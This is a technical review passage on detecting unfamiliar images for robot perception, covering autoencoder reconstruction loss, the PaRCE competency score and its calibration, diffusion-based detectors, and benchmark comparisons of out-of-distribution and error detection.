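Richter and Roy also trained their detector on images of handwritten digits, and it flagged letters in unusual fonts as novel. Rausch and colleagues reproduced this result, with no errors on 100 digits and 100 letters. They then made the test harder by removing the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training set. The autoencoder missed 83% of these unknown digits, presumably because a network that can rebuild an 8 can already produce most of the curves in a 3.

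A classifier that labeled an image novel when its highest softmax value was below 0.99 had the opposite weakness, missing 14% of the unknown digits but 69% of the letters.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes a more basic failure, in which an autoencoder extends the pattern it learned beyond the bounds of the training data, as with the white panel, so even obvious anomalies can go undetected. Other anomalies are missed because their codes lie on the boundary between two normal classes. The paper recommends that users at least check a trained autoencoder for out-of-bounds reconstruction.

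A score that averages over the whole image can also miss small objects. An astronaut who covers 1% of the picture and differs from the rebuilt ground by 0.5 adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error, which is below the example's threshold of 0.01. Some methods therefore examine regions separately, for instance by inpainting, which erases a region and fills it in from its surroundings.

Performance also depends on how varied the familiar scenes are. In *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images* (Kratz, 2019), a master's thesis, two of three autoencoder-based detectors reliably recognised new weather and landscapes on simulated roads with little variation, but all three did worse on real traffic images. Richter and Roy had expected pixel errors to work less well on more varied images. Mars may be an easier setting. *Novelty Detection in Rover Based Planetary Surface Images Using Autoencoders*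 (2026) reports an AUROC more than 7% above the previous best for finding novelties in Martian images. However, that system selects images of scientific interest, so a miss loses an observation but does not endanger the rover.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

A detector that flagged every unfamiliar image would still not show whether a robot was about to crash. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) tested a novelty rule like Richter and Roy's on recordings from a remote-control car. The training data came from one building, and the test data, 29,138 short motions, came from another with different hallways, floors and walls. They measured novelty as the negative log-likelihood from a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a probability distribution over codes. This score is closely related to reconstruction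 loss. The car called for human help whenever the score passed a threshold, and they assumed that help always prevented a crash.

With the threshold set so that the car drove itself half the time, the novelty rule averted 23.6% of crashes. Calling for help at random half the time would avert about 50%, so the score was worse than chance at identifying dangerous moments. This may be because a blank wall filling the picture just before a crash is easy to reconstruct. A plain network that predicted collisions averted 85.3%.

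Richter and Roy's robot has an advantage over this rule because it also uses a collision predictor when the image is familiar. But combining a collision predictor with a novelty score did not help McAllister and colleagues' car. When the car drove itself 80% of the time, the collision predictor averted 64.9% of crashes by itself and 35.5% when combined with the novelty score.

McAllister and colleagues make better use of the autoencoder by drawing several codes for each image, decoding them into images that resemble the training data, and running the collision network on all of them. If only the ceiling colour is new, the rebuilt images may differ in colour, but the collision predictions should agree. If an unfamiliar traffic cone blocks the way, the rebuilt images may show different objects, and the predictions spread out. In simulation, uncertainty rose when an unfamiliar cone came into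 view. On the real car's data, the method raised the share of crashes averted by an ensemble from 89.6% to 91.4% at 50% autonomy, but lowered it from 65.2% to 64.0% at 90% autonomy. Most of the protection therefore came from the collision predictor itself.

### Comparing only what matters for steering

Another option is to remove irrelevant detail before measuring the loss. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) argues that the shape of clouds or the colour of shop signs should not affect a steering decision. Its system runs the image through a steering network and computes a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the chosen angle. An autoencoder then compresses this map from 9,600 pixels to 16 numbers and rebuilds it.

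Chen and colleagues also replaced the mean squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two images. Apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero, its formula is

SSIM = [2μ_x μ_y / (μ_x² + μ_y²)] × [2σ_xy / (σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance, and σ_xy the covariance of the original and rebuilt patches. Suppose the original patch has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A rebuilt patch that is 0.1 brighter everywhere has an SSIM of 0.98. A flat grey patch with the right mean has an SSIM of 0, because it has lost all the structure. Yet the mean squared error is 0.01 in both cases.

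The system was trained on street images from California and tested on 500 new street images and 500 images from an indoor track for model cars. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for the streets and almost 0 for the track, and the detector flagged every track image. Saliency maps separated the two sets better than raw images did, and SSIM improved the separation further. SSIM also distinguished street images with added noise from clean ones, which mean squared error could not do.

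However, a street and an indoor track are very different, so the test provides little evidence about how the method handles a single new object on a familiar road. The filter may remove such an object if the steering network has not learned to respond to it. A later paper from the same group, *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, also bases novelty detection on what the prediction model has learned.

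### Comparing the labels

Rausch and colleagues made two changes to reduce the 83% miss rate. They first matched the size of the bottleneck, the network's middle layer, to the number of known classes. For n classes, their rule allows between log₂ n (rounded up) and n neurons, which is three to seven for the seven known digits. Their best network had seven neurons in the middle layer, instead of the original 50, and wider layers on either side. It missed 8% of the unknown digits and raised false alarms on 8% of the known ones. They found these layer sizes by experimenting on the same task, so the result may not carry over to other images.

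The second change was to compare labels instead of pixels. The classifier labels both the original and the rebuilt image, and the detector flags the original as novel if the labels differ. This caught all 100 unknown digits and all 100 letters, although with only 100 images of each, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. False alarms rose to 20%. Rausch and colleagues accept this because they consider misses more dangerous, but a robot that flagged a fifth of its familiar images as novel would spend much of its time in fallback.

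The comparison could also fail on the lunar rover. An autoencoder trained on images of an empty moon might replace the astronaut with smooth ground. If the classifier labelled both the original and the reconstruction "smooth ground", the detector would find no difference, even though the pixels there had changed completely.

### Restricting what the decoder can rebuild

The detector missed the white panel because the decoder could reconstruct it from a code of 0.95, which no training image had produced. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) adds a test of how far the code is from the training codes. If the training codes have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the panel's code is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the detector can flag it despite a loss of zero.

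A memory module makes the decoder work from codes stored during training. If the highest stored code is 0.6, the decoder rebuilds the panel with a brightness of 0.6, and the loss is 0.06, which is above the threshold. Neither method helps when an unfamiliar image has an ordinary code and the decoder rebuilds it well. Memory banks, which Zhang describes in factory inspection, use no decoder and instead measure how far each patch of an image is from stored normal patches.

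The decoder can also reconstruct the image from the features extracted by the perception model's own encoder. This could help with the dogs that Li and colleagues' network could not distinguish from cats. Given cat-like features, the decoder should produce something like a cat, and comparing it with the photograph could expose the difference. But classifiers also discard harmless details, so the decoder would reconstruct familiar images less accurately too.

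Other systems reconstruct features instead of pixels. Zhang describes Dinomaly, which reconstructs the features of a fixed encoder and adds noise at the bottleneck to keep the decoder from simply copying its input. For robots, a density model of the features may work better than a decoder. In *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, the best of several detectors modelled density with a normalizing flow on features from colour, depth and surface-direction images, and reached an AUROC above 0.95.

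### Reconstruction with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training images. Testing a new image involves adding noise to it, having the model estimate the clean image, and measuring how much the estimate differs from the original. The noise acts as the bottleneck because it destroys detail that the model must then fill in. With little noise, the model keeps almost everything, including unfamiliar objects, while a lot of noise makes it replace harmless detail too. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), a method for learning control from recorded data, therefore measures the error at several noise levels.

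Zhang measured this trade-off on pictures of factory products with artificial defects. After five denoising steps, the rebuilt image kept a median of 58% of the defect, so a defect that differed from its surroundings by 0.5 would differ from its rebuilt version by only about 0.21. A single step kept 34% but also blurred normal texture. The detection score (average precision over pixels, out of 100) fell by about 22 points on carpet and leather but rose by 3 on grids. None of ten changes to the denoising procedure or the model's training raised the overall score above 78.7. Retraining the model and adding a second network to detect further evidence of defects raised the overall score from 76.8 to 80.7.

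Better denoising alone cannot solve the problem, as Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, proved. For an ideal denoiser trained on familiar images, the average losses satisfy

loss(unfamiliar) − loss(familiar) = [difficulty(unfamiliar) − difficulty(familiar)] + mismatch.

The difficulty of a kind of image is the error that remains even with a denoiser made for that kind. The mismatch is the extra error from using the denoiser for familiar images on unfamiliar ones, and it is never negative. Suppose the difficulty is 0.05 for familiar boulder fields and 0.01 for unfamiliar smooth walls, and the mismatch for the walls is 0.02. The average loss is then 0.05 for the boulders and 0.03 for the walls, so ranking by loss wrongly makes the boulders appear less familiar than the walls.

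Javid and colleagues therefore add a second measurement. They change the noisy image slightly in random directions and record how strongly the features inside the denoiser respond. They use familiar images to put both measurements on a common scale, then add them with a chosen weight. On 12 pairs of image collections, the combined method's average AUROC was about 6 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method, and it ran more than 30 times faster. One pair consists of celebrity faces and house numbers, which differ across the whole picture. A rover may instead have to notice one astronaut in an otherwise familiar landscape.

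## How can a probabilistic model and reconstruction error be combined in one score?

PaRCE (Probabilistic and Reconstruction-based Competency Estimation) multiplies two probabilities. The first is the probability that the label is right, given an in-distribution image, for which it uses the classifier's largest softmax output. The second is the probability that the image is in-distribution, which it estimates from an autoencoder's reconstruction loss. The product estimates the lower bound on competency and is high only when the classifier is confident and the loss is low. A newer method instead uses the loss to set a temperature that lowers the prediction's confidence on unfamiliar images.

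### From a loss to a probability

Pohland and Tomlin's earlier score used logistic regression on Mahalanobis distances to estimate the in-distribution probability. PaRCE instead uses an autoencoder, which can learn from familiar images alone. PaRCE also uses the classifier's own softmax output, whereas the earlier score required a second, calibrated classifier.

The autoencoder's encoder has the same architecture as the classifier, and its decoder reverses that architecture. Pohland and Tomlin argue that this design connects the autoencoder's code to the classifier's features, so a high reconstruction loss indicates that those features represent the image poorly. The connection may be loose, though, because two networks with the same layers can learn different features if one is trained to rebuild the image and the other only to label it.

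Some kinds of scene are harder to reconstruct than others, so PaRCE treats each class separately. Pohland and Tomlin run the autoencoder on a holdout set of familiar images and, for each class c, fit a Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c to the reconstruction losses. The high losses of boulder fields would then no longer lower their competency scores if they had their own label, but still would if they shared one with smooth ground.

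The true class of a new image is unknown, so PaRCE averages over the classes, weighting each by its softmax share p_c:

P(D | X) ≈ Σ_c p_c × P(D | class c).

For each class, the in-distribution term is

P(D | class c) ≈ 1 − Φ( (ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z ),

where ℓ is the image's reconstruction loss, z is a constant that calibration sets, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Multiplying the average by the largest softmax share, p_max, gives the full score:

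PaRCE(X) = p_max × Σ_c p_c [ 1 − Φ( (ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z ) ].

The term in square brackets is close to 1 for low losses and close to 0 for high ones. It equals 0.5 at a loss of 2μ_c + zσ_c, which acts as a soft cutoff for the class.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, smooth ground and crater edges, and assigns an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The mean holdout losses are 0.010 for smooth ground and 0.012 for crater edges, both with a standard deviation of 0.002. With z set to −3, the cutoffs are 0.016 and 0.018.

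| Loss | Term for smooth ground | Term for crater edge | Weighted average | PaRCE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.88 |
| 0.014 | 0.500 | 0.977 | 0.548 | 0.49 |
| 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

For the first row, the smooth-ground term is 1 − Φ((0.010 − 0.020)/0.002 + 3) = 1 − Φ(−2) = 0.977. A loss of 0.010 is the average for smooth ground, and the score of 0.88 is slightly below the softmax probability of 0.9. At a loss of 0.020, the score drops to 0.015, although the classifier is just as confident. More than 90% of that score comes from the crater-edge term, because the loss is less unusual for that class.

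When the reconstruction loss is low, the score nearly equals the softmax share, so PaRCE can't correct a classifier that confidently mislabels an image the autoencoder rebuilds well. The white panel that the toy autoencoder rebuilt perfectly would get an in-distribution probability close to 1.

### How calibration sets z

Pohland and Tomlin choose z so that the mean score over the holdout images equals the classifier's accuracy on them. If the classifier gets 90% of these images right, their scores should average about 0.90. Raising z raises every cutoff and therefore every score. They search in steps of 0.05 and keep the value of z that brings the mean score closest to the accuracy.

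They do not discuss the limits of this rule, but several follow from the formula. The in-distribution term cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed the softmax share. If a classifier is right 95% of the time but its mean confidence is 0.92, no value of z can raise the mean score to 0.95.

The more common case is an overconfident classifier. Suppose its mean confidence is 0.97 and its accuracy is 0.90. The in-distribution terms then have to average about 0.93 on images that are all in-distribution, so z lowers the cutoffs until enough familiar images look somewhat unfamiliar. If the losses of a class follow the fitted Gaussian and confidence is unrelated to loss, the average term is

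average in-distribution term = Φ(k/√2),

where k is the number of standard deviations between the mean loss and the cutoff. An average of 0.93 puts the cutoff about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. With the same confidence and an accuracy of 0.96, it would be 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. How strictly PaRCE tests for unfamiliarity therefore depends on how overconfident the classifier is, which has no necessary connection with what the robot might encounter.

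If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its mean confidence already equals its accuracy, so any in-distribution term below 1 would make the mean score too low. The rule would then keep increasing z until the reconstruction loss no longer affected the score. Correcting the softmax shares with temperature scaling before setting z by this rule could therefore weaken the detection of unfamiliar images. Setting the cutoff separately, for instance at a chosen percentile of the holdout losses, would be safer.

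The rule also matches only the mean score to the classifier's overall accuracy. Suppose half the holdout images score 0.99 and the classifier labels 85% of them correctly, while the other half score 0.81 and it labels 95% of them correctly. The mean score and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the scores count as calibrated under the rule, even though the classifier is wrong more often on the images with higher scores. The expected calibration error would be 0.14.

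Calibration uses only familiar images, so it does not measure how often the classifier is right on unfamiliar ones. A score of 0.2 on an unfamiliar scene does not mean that one in five such labels would be correct. In later work, Pohland and Tomlin say that calibration makes the score directly reflect prediction accuracy, but the procedure supports that claim only for the average over familiar images.

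### The mean enters twice

The formula does not match the percentile that Pohland and Tomlin describe in words. They describe the in-distribution term as the probability that an image's loss falls within the lowest N% of losses for familiar images, and they convert N to z using the Gaussian distribution. For N = 95, z is 1.645, so one would expect the cutoff to be the 95th percentile of a class, μ_c + 1.645σ_c. The formula instead puts it at 2μ_c + 1.645σ_c.

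The extra mean enters in the first line of the derivation, which sets the term equal to

P( L_c > ℓ − (μ_c + zσ_c) ),

where L_c is the loss of a random familiar image of class c. The right-hand side is the amount by which the new image's loss exceeds the percentile, so it is zero for an image exactly at the percentile. But L_c is a complete loss with a mean of μ_c. Converting L_c to a standard normal variable subtracts μ_c from the right-hand side again, and this second subtraction produces the 2μ_c. If the comparison used L_c − μ_c, the deviation of a familiar loss from its mean, the result would be

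1 − Φ( (ℓ − μ_c)/σ_c − z ),

with its cutoff at the percentile described.

Calibration can hide the difference. The published cutoff can also be written as

2μ_c + zσ_c = μ_c + (z + μ_c/σ_c)σ_c,

so a z that is lower by μ_c/σ_c cancels the extra mean. But there is only one z for all classes, and it can cancel the extra mean everywhere only if μ_c/σ_c is the same for every class. In the example, this ratio is 5 for smooth ground and 6 for crater edges. With z at −3, the cutoffs lie 2 and 3 standard deviations above the class means, which correspond to the 97.7th and 99.9th percentiles.

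The choice of formula can change the robot's decision. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds an unfamiliar object with a loss of 0.016, and the classifier labels it "crater edge" with a softmax probability of 0.99. The published formula gives a score of 0.83, while the single-mean formula, with both cutoffs at 2 standard deviations, gives 0.49. Only the second score is below the 0.8 threshold that Pohland and Tomlin used for navigation.

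A negative z also makes the cutoff fall as the spread of a class's losses grows, although a class with more variable losses should have a higher cutoff. If the standard deviation for smooth ground were 0.004 instead of 0.002, its cutoff would fall from 0.014 to 0.008, which is below the class mean. An image of smooth ground with an average loss would then have an in-distribution term of only 0.31.

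The practical effect depends on how much μ_c/σ_c differs between real classes. Removing the extra mean has no drawback, and z can then be set again in the same way.

The two PaRCE papers also present z differently. The classification paper calibrates it to holdout accuracy, while the parameter list for the navigation experiments gives a confidence value of 95 and refers readers to the classification paper for the calibration. If Pohland and Tomlin had simply converted 95 to z = 1.645, the image with a loss of 0.020 in the first example would score 0.86 instead of 0.015, and the rover would rely on its perception. The single-mean formula with the same z would give 0.001. Most unfamiliar images in the navigation paper scored below 0.3, so either their losses were more than twice the class averages or the experiments used a calibrated z. Anyone reimplementing the score should therefore calibrate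 z and check the resulting cutoffs against the holdout losses.

### A tail probability is not the probability of being familiar

Even with a single mean, the in-distribution term would not be the probability that an image is in-distribution. With z at zero, it would be the share of familiar images in the class that have a higher loss than the new one, much like the ranking of distances in Rajendran and LeVine's ALICE score. A nonzero z shifts this share up or down. To get the actual probability, one needs Bayes' rule:

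P(D | ℓ) = P(ℓ | D) P(D) / [ P(ℓ | D) P(D) + P(ℓ | not D) P(not D) ].

This also requires the typical losses of unfamiliar images and how often the robot encounters such images, neither of which enters PaRCE.

Suppose the classifier is certain that an image shows smooth ground, and the loss is 0.015. With z at −3, PaRCE gives an in-distribution probability of 0.31. Suppose also that the losses of unfamiliar images follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.004. If half of the images the robot encounters are unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.16 that this one is familiar. If only 1% are unfamiliar, it gives 0.95. PaRCE's value is 0.31 in both cases, so a rover may treat many familiar images as unreliable on a long drive over ordinary ground, and rely on too many unfamiliar ones as it approaches a lunar base.

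Designers rarely know how often unfamiliar scenes will occur, and leaving that figure out lets PaRCE work without unfamiliar examples. Because of this omission, its output is better read as a score between 0 and 1 than as a probability to use in a risk calculation. The score also may not remain a true lower bound on competency, because the in-distribution term can be higher than the actual probability.

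The score also uses the softmax shares inconsistently. Pohland and Tomlin point out that a classifier can estimate the probability of each class only for in-distribution images, and they interpret the largest share that way. But when they average the in-distribution terms over the classes, they treat the shares as valid for any image. For an unfamiliar object, the classifier's arbitrary label then determines which cutoff applies. The object with a loss of 0.016 scored 0.83 when the classifier labeled it a crater edge, but it would have scored 0.16 if the classifier had labeled it smooth ground with equal confidence.

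### Raising the score by editing the image

PaRCE is a smooth function of the pixels, so one can calculate which small changes to an image would raise its score. Pohland and Tomlin (2025) used this to explain low scores in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*. They looked for a similar image that scores above the threshold, so that the difference between the two would show what was wrong with the original. If the similar image is darker, for example, the original was probably too bright. Language models were much better at naming the cause of a low score when such an image was added to the query.

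Five ways of finding a high-scoring counterpart were tested on 600 low-scoring lunar images and 600 low-scoring pictures of speed limit signs. The images scored low because of unfamiliar content or changes in brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation. The simplest method adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score while penalising visible change. It raised 80% of the lunar images and 98% of the signs above the threshold with only slight changes. The average perceptual difference was 0.02 for the lunar images and 0.01 for the signs. Replacing each image with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed it far more, by an average of 0.59 for the lunar images and 0.49 for the signs.

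A higher score did not mean that the image had become more familiar. Pohland and Tomlin compared the edited images with the calibration images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two collections of images are more alike. For the signs, the distance rose from 30 to 84. A camera is unlikely to produce such carefully chosen changes by chance, but someone who wanted the robot to trust a bad image could calculate them.

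The experiment is also relevant to the claim that the autoencoder's code reflects the classifier's features. When the method edited the sign images, the codes barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the original and edited images (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The classifier's features changed much more, with a similarity of 0.54. On the lunar images, both similarities stayed above 0.96. The two networks can therefore respond very differently to the same change, even though their architectures match. For the signs, much of the increase in the score probably came from the softmax share rather than from a lower loss.

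Pohland and Tomlin still describe PaRCE in this work as the largest softmax probability multiplied by the probability that the image is in-distribution, with calibration on familiar images. Pohland has since written a doctoral dissertation under Tomlin, *Confidence-Aware Planning for the Safe Deployment of Deep Learning-Enabled Robot Navigation Systems*, listed in Berkeley's *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026).

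### Using the loss to set a temperature

An alternative to multiplying the two quantities is to use one to adjust the other. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving race car. One network uses a camera image to predict the probability that the car will still be safe a given number of steps later. An autoencoder measures how unfamiliar the recent images are, and this measurement helps set the temperature that scales the prediction.

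The unfamiliarity score is

r = (loss − μ) / (2σ), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where the loss is an average over the last few frames, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on held-out familiar images. If μ is 0.010 and σ is 0.002, a loss of 0.012 gives r = 0.5, and any loss of 0.014 or more gives r = 1. The limit keeps the score in a fixed range, but it also means that a slightly blurred image and a completely foreign one can have the same effect on the temperature.

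A higher temperature moves a prediction between two outcomes towards 0.5. At a temperature of 3, a predicted safety of 0.95 becomes 0.73, and one of 0.05 becomes 0.27, so unfamiliarity can make a dangerous situation look less dangerous. PaRCE's in-distribution term, by contrast, can only lower a score. That is the safer direction of error for a planner that stops whenever the score is low, but it makes the score less useful as an estimate of the true probability.

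Unlike PaRCE, this method uses altered images to learn how reliability changes as images become less familiar. Mao and colleagues fitted the temperature on both familiar and artificially altered images, without retraining the safety predictor. They also averaged the predictor's outputs over each image and eight copies with small random changes in contrast, colour saturation and noise. They then tested the car under four conditions absent from training: darkness, blur, a steering or throttle bias, and a processing delay. The average expected calibration error was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best of the existing methods they tested.

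Mao and colleagues added a second score to test the common assumption that reconstruction loss would miss faults like the last two, which affect the car's movement and not its camera. This score is based on the steering record and on uncertainty in a network that predicts how the scene will develop. It improved calibration little, because a faulty car drifts off its usual path until the camera images become unfamiliar, which raises the reconstruction loss too. The second score still helped to detect such faults, and it responds to them directly rather than through their effect on the images.

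The method assumes that, for a given prediction and given unfamiliarity scores, the car's chance of staying safe is about the same whatever caused the change. Otherwise, a temperature learned from artificial changes would be wrong for real darkness or blur. The four tests support this assumption for one small car. McAllister and colleagues' recordings from another small car are a reason for caution, because a closely related novelty score did worse than chance there at identifying the moments before a crash.

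## Which scores best separate correct, wrong and unfamiliar images?

The best score depends on which images need to be separated. In Pohland and Tomlin's tests on lunar and park images, PaRCE was the best at separating correctly classified images from unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones, while ensembles and temperature scaling were better at finding misclassified familiar images. Larger benchmarks by other researchers similarly show that different methods do best at detecting unfamiliar images and at detecting errors. The rankings in those benchmarks also change with the network, its training and how far the new images are from the familiar ones.

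### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong labels

Pohland and Tomlin compared PaRCE with eleven other scores on three datasets. The unfamiliar images show astronauts in the lunar dataset and 20 km/h signs in the dataset of German speed limit signs. In the third dataset, from a park, the classifier learned from pictures of forest and grass, and the unfamiliar images show the area around a pavilion.

The table gives results for seven of the scores. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the false positive rate at 95% detection. The lunar figures are the ones Pohland and Tomlin published with their navigation experiments.

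| Score | Lunar, correct vs wrong | Lunar, correct vs OOD | Park, correct vs wrong | Park, correct vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 / 100% | 0.76 / 100% | 0.67 / 100% | 0.69 / 100% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.91 / 100% | 0.76 / 100% | 0.87 / 31% | 0.56 / 100% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.92 / 49% | 0.81 / 64% | 0.41 / 99% | 0.62 / 97% |
| Ensemble | 0.93 / 28% | 0.79 / 100% | 0.64 / 100% | 0.85 / 100% |
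| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 / 58% | 0.81 / 58% | 0.71 / 75% | 0.96 / 27% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 / 41% | 0.87 / 37% | 0.54 / 100% | 0.97 / 10% |
| PaRCE | 0.88 / 59% | 0.99 / 8% | 0.58 / 73% | 0.98 / 3% |

PaRCE has a large advantage on unfamiliar images in the lunar dataset but a small one in the park dataset, where the distance to the nearest training images in feature space works almost as well. On the speed limit signs, PaRCE tied with plain softmax. A 20 km/h sign has the same red ring and zero as the familiar signs, so the autoencoder could probably reconstruct most of it, much as Rausch and colleagues' network reconstructed digits that were not in its training data.

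For detecting wrong labels, multiplying the softmax share by the in-distribution term lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.88 on the moon and from 0.67 to 0.58 in the park. The term penalises familiar scenes that are hard to reconstruct, many of which the classifier may label correctly. Including the term did reduce the false alarms at 95% detection.

On the park images, temperature scaling raised the AUROC for wrong labels from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered the AUROC for OOD images from 0.69 to 0.56. With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change how images rank. Rounding may also play a part, because single precision stores a softmax probability of 0.99999999 as exactly 1, and dividing the logits by a larger number can separate images that were tied at 1. On the lunar images, temperature scaling had almost no effect.

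### Telling wrong from unfamiliar

Pohland and Tomlin also tested whether each score separates misclassified images from OOD ones, but some of the figures they report cannot be right. The AUROC can be at most 0.5 plus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two groups of scores. For ensembles on the lunar images, they report a distance of 0.01, which allows an AUROC of at most about 0.51, but they give an AUROC of 0.78. They also write that ensembles often gave OOD images higher scores than misclassified ones, which would suggest an AUROC below 0.5.

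The reported values are nearly identical to those for correct against OOD images, most likely because the calculation pooled all in-distribution images, most of which the classifier labels correctly. The distances are more believable and still favour PaRCE, which scores 0.70 on the lunar images, compared with 0.29 for nearest neighbours, the next best. Every AUROC in the table above is compatible with its published distance.

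### Altered images

Camera failures can also affect the whole image. Pohland and Tomlin changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation of familiar images. They left out blur and sharpness, which often had little effect on accuracy. They grouped the alterations by the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, as high (at least 90%), medium (50% to 90%) or low (under 50%). A good score should fall from the high group to the medium group, and again to the low group.

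PaRCE led on most measures. Its AUROC for separating the high and low groups was 0.83 on the lunar images, 0.87 on the signs and 0.87 in the park, compared with 0.68, 0.81 and 0.70 for the best other method on each dataset. PaRCE probably did better because noise or a change in brightness alters the pixels directly, so the reconstruction loss rises even when the classifier stays confident. On the lunar and park images, softmax stayed near its maximum for most pictures regardless of accuracy.

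Nearest neighbours was very good at recognising the pavilion, but it had an AUROC of 0.49 on the altered park images and 0.23 on the altered signs, where it usually rated badly damaged images as more familiar than lightly damaged ones. PaRCE separated medium from low accuracy in the park with an AUROC of only 0.57, slightly behind two other methods.

Even so, PaRCE's false positive rates stayed between 68% and 93%, partly because of how the test defines its groups. Suppose the classifier is right on 96% of the images in the high group and 30% of those in the low group, and a perfect score gives 1 to every correctly classified image and 0 to every other image. Only 70% of the low group would score 0, so to catch 95% of that group, the system would also have to flag images that score 1, which means flagging every image. The perfect score would have a false positive rate of 100% and an AUROC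 of 0.83. A good competency score can therefore still have a high false positive rate in this test.

The other part is a real weakness, because more than 5% of the images in the worse group scored as high as most images in the better one. Pixelation, for example, removes the fine detail that is hardest for an autoencoder to rebuild, so it could lower the loss while ruining the prediction.

These figures also deserve some caution. An AUROC cannot be lower than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for the same comparison, but for nearest neighbours on the altered park images the distance is 0.71 and the AUROC is 0.49, so the two measures evidently describe different comparisons. PaRCE separates the high and low groups best by both measures on all three datasets, so that ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

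### Speed and missing rivals

PaRCE took about 0.03 seconds per lunar image and 0.02 per park image. Softmax took 0.0001 seconds, nearest neighbours 0.01 to 0.03, ensembles 0.04 to 0.05, the Mahalanobis distance 0.07 and dropout 0.2 to 0.3. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover travels about 2 centimetres while PaRCE scores an image and about 24 centimetres while dropout does. PaRCE is therefore fast enough for a slow vehicle. An ensemble is too, but it requires training several networks first.

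The most important gap in the comparison is that none of the eleven rival methods reconstructs the image. Pohland and Tomlin write that they left out existing reconstruction-based detectors because they found them "quite memory-intensive". Memory use is a fair reason not to run one on a rover, but leaving them out makes it unclear how much of PaRCE's lead comes from its particular formula. A plain autoencoder with a threshold on its loss, as Richter and Roy used, might detect the astronauts just as well. Comparing PaRCE with its own reconstruction loss, without the softmax share and the class averages, would resolve much of this uncertainty with little extra work.

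Pohland and Tomlin also assembled the datasets themselves, taking the speed limit signs from a public collection. This was reasonable because the usual benchmarks show animals, everyday objects or digits, which are of little use for evaluating outdoor robot navigation. But the lunar images come from a simulator, and each dataset has only one kind of unfamiliar content. An astronaut or a pavilion changes many pixels, which suits reconstruction-based methods. The tie on the speed limit signs may better indicate how the methods compare on unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones.

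### Rankings that change with the network

How a network was trained can determine which detector works best on it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training recipes, and no detector was best for all of them. Average detection improved with the networks' accuracy up to a point, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy by mixing training images together. According to the study, detectors also usually come with settings tuned for a standard recipe, which can bias a comparison. This could have affected Pohland and Tomlin's tests if they ran the rival methods with default settings.

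Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also varied the architecture. They compared 22 scores on four collections of small images and sorted the OOD collections into near, middle and far by how closely they resembled the training images in the feature space of a separate vision model. They looked for groups of top scores with no statistically significant difference between them, rather than a single best score.

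For detecting misclassified familiar images, softmax and other scores computed from the class probabilities were among the best on both architectures tested. For OOD images, the best scores depended on the architecture. On a convolutional network, the older type of image classifier that PaRCE was built for, scores based on the raw logits did best for near OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features did best as the images became less familiar. On vision transformers, a newer type, most of the best scores rebuild the features from a few principal components and measure what is left over.

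That last result gives some independent support to reconstruction, although these scores rebuild the classifier's features, while PaRCE rebuilds the image. The benchmark also supports treating each class separately. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rebuilt the features using only the predicted class's components, the reconstruction score improved in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on transformers.

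They then tried to predict which detectors would suit a new network, using only the geometry of its features on the training images and no OOD examples. For a second convolutional network, the predicted shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did. For transformers, a random shortlist of the same size was about as good. A developer who uses a transformer should still expect to test several detectors on images from the robot's own surroundings.

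None of these benchmarks involves driving, and all use whole-image labels. Dario and colleagues point out that researchers have proposed very few monitors for object detection, which many vehicles need.

### Does finding unfamiliar images also find errors?

A score that detects out-of-distribution (OOD) images well often does not detect a model's errors well. Guérin and colleagues found that very good results on OOD images can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results does not identify the one that catches the most errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several more recent studies in which methods designed for OOD detection did worse at detecting failures.

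Shin and Kim (2026) measured the gap on ImageNet classifiers in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Their test images show known classes in difficult forms, such as corrupted photographs, drawings and unusually hard natural scenes, so each image has a correct label the classifier could choose. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions on three networks, averaged over 77 kinds and degrees of change.

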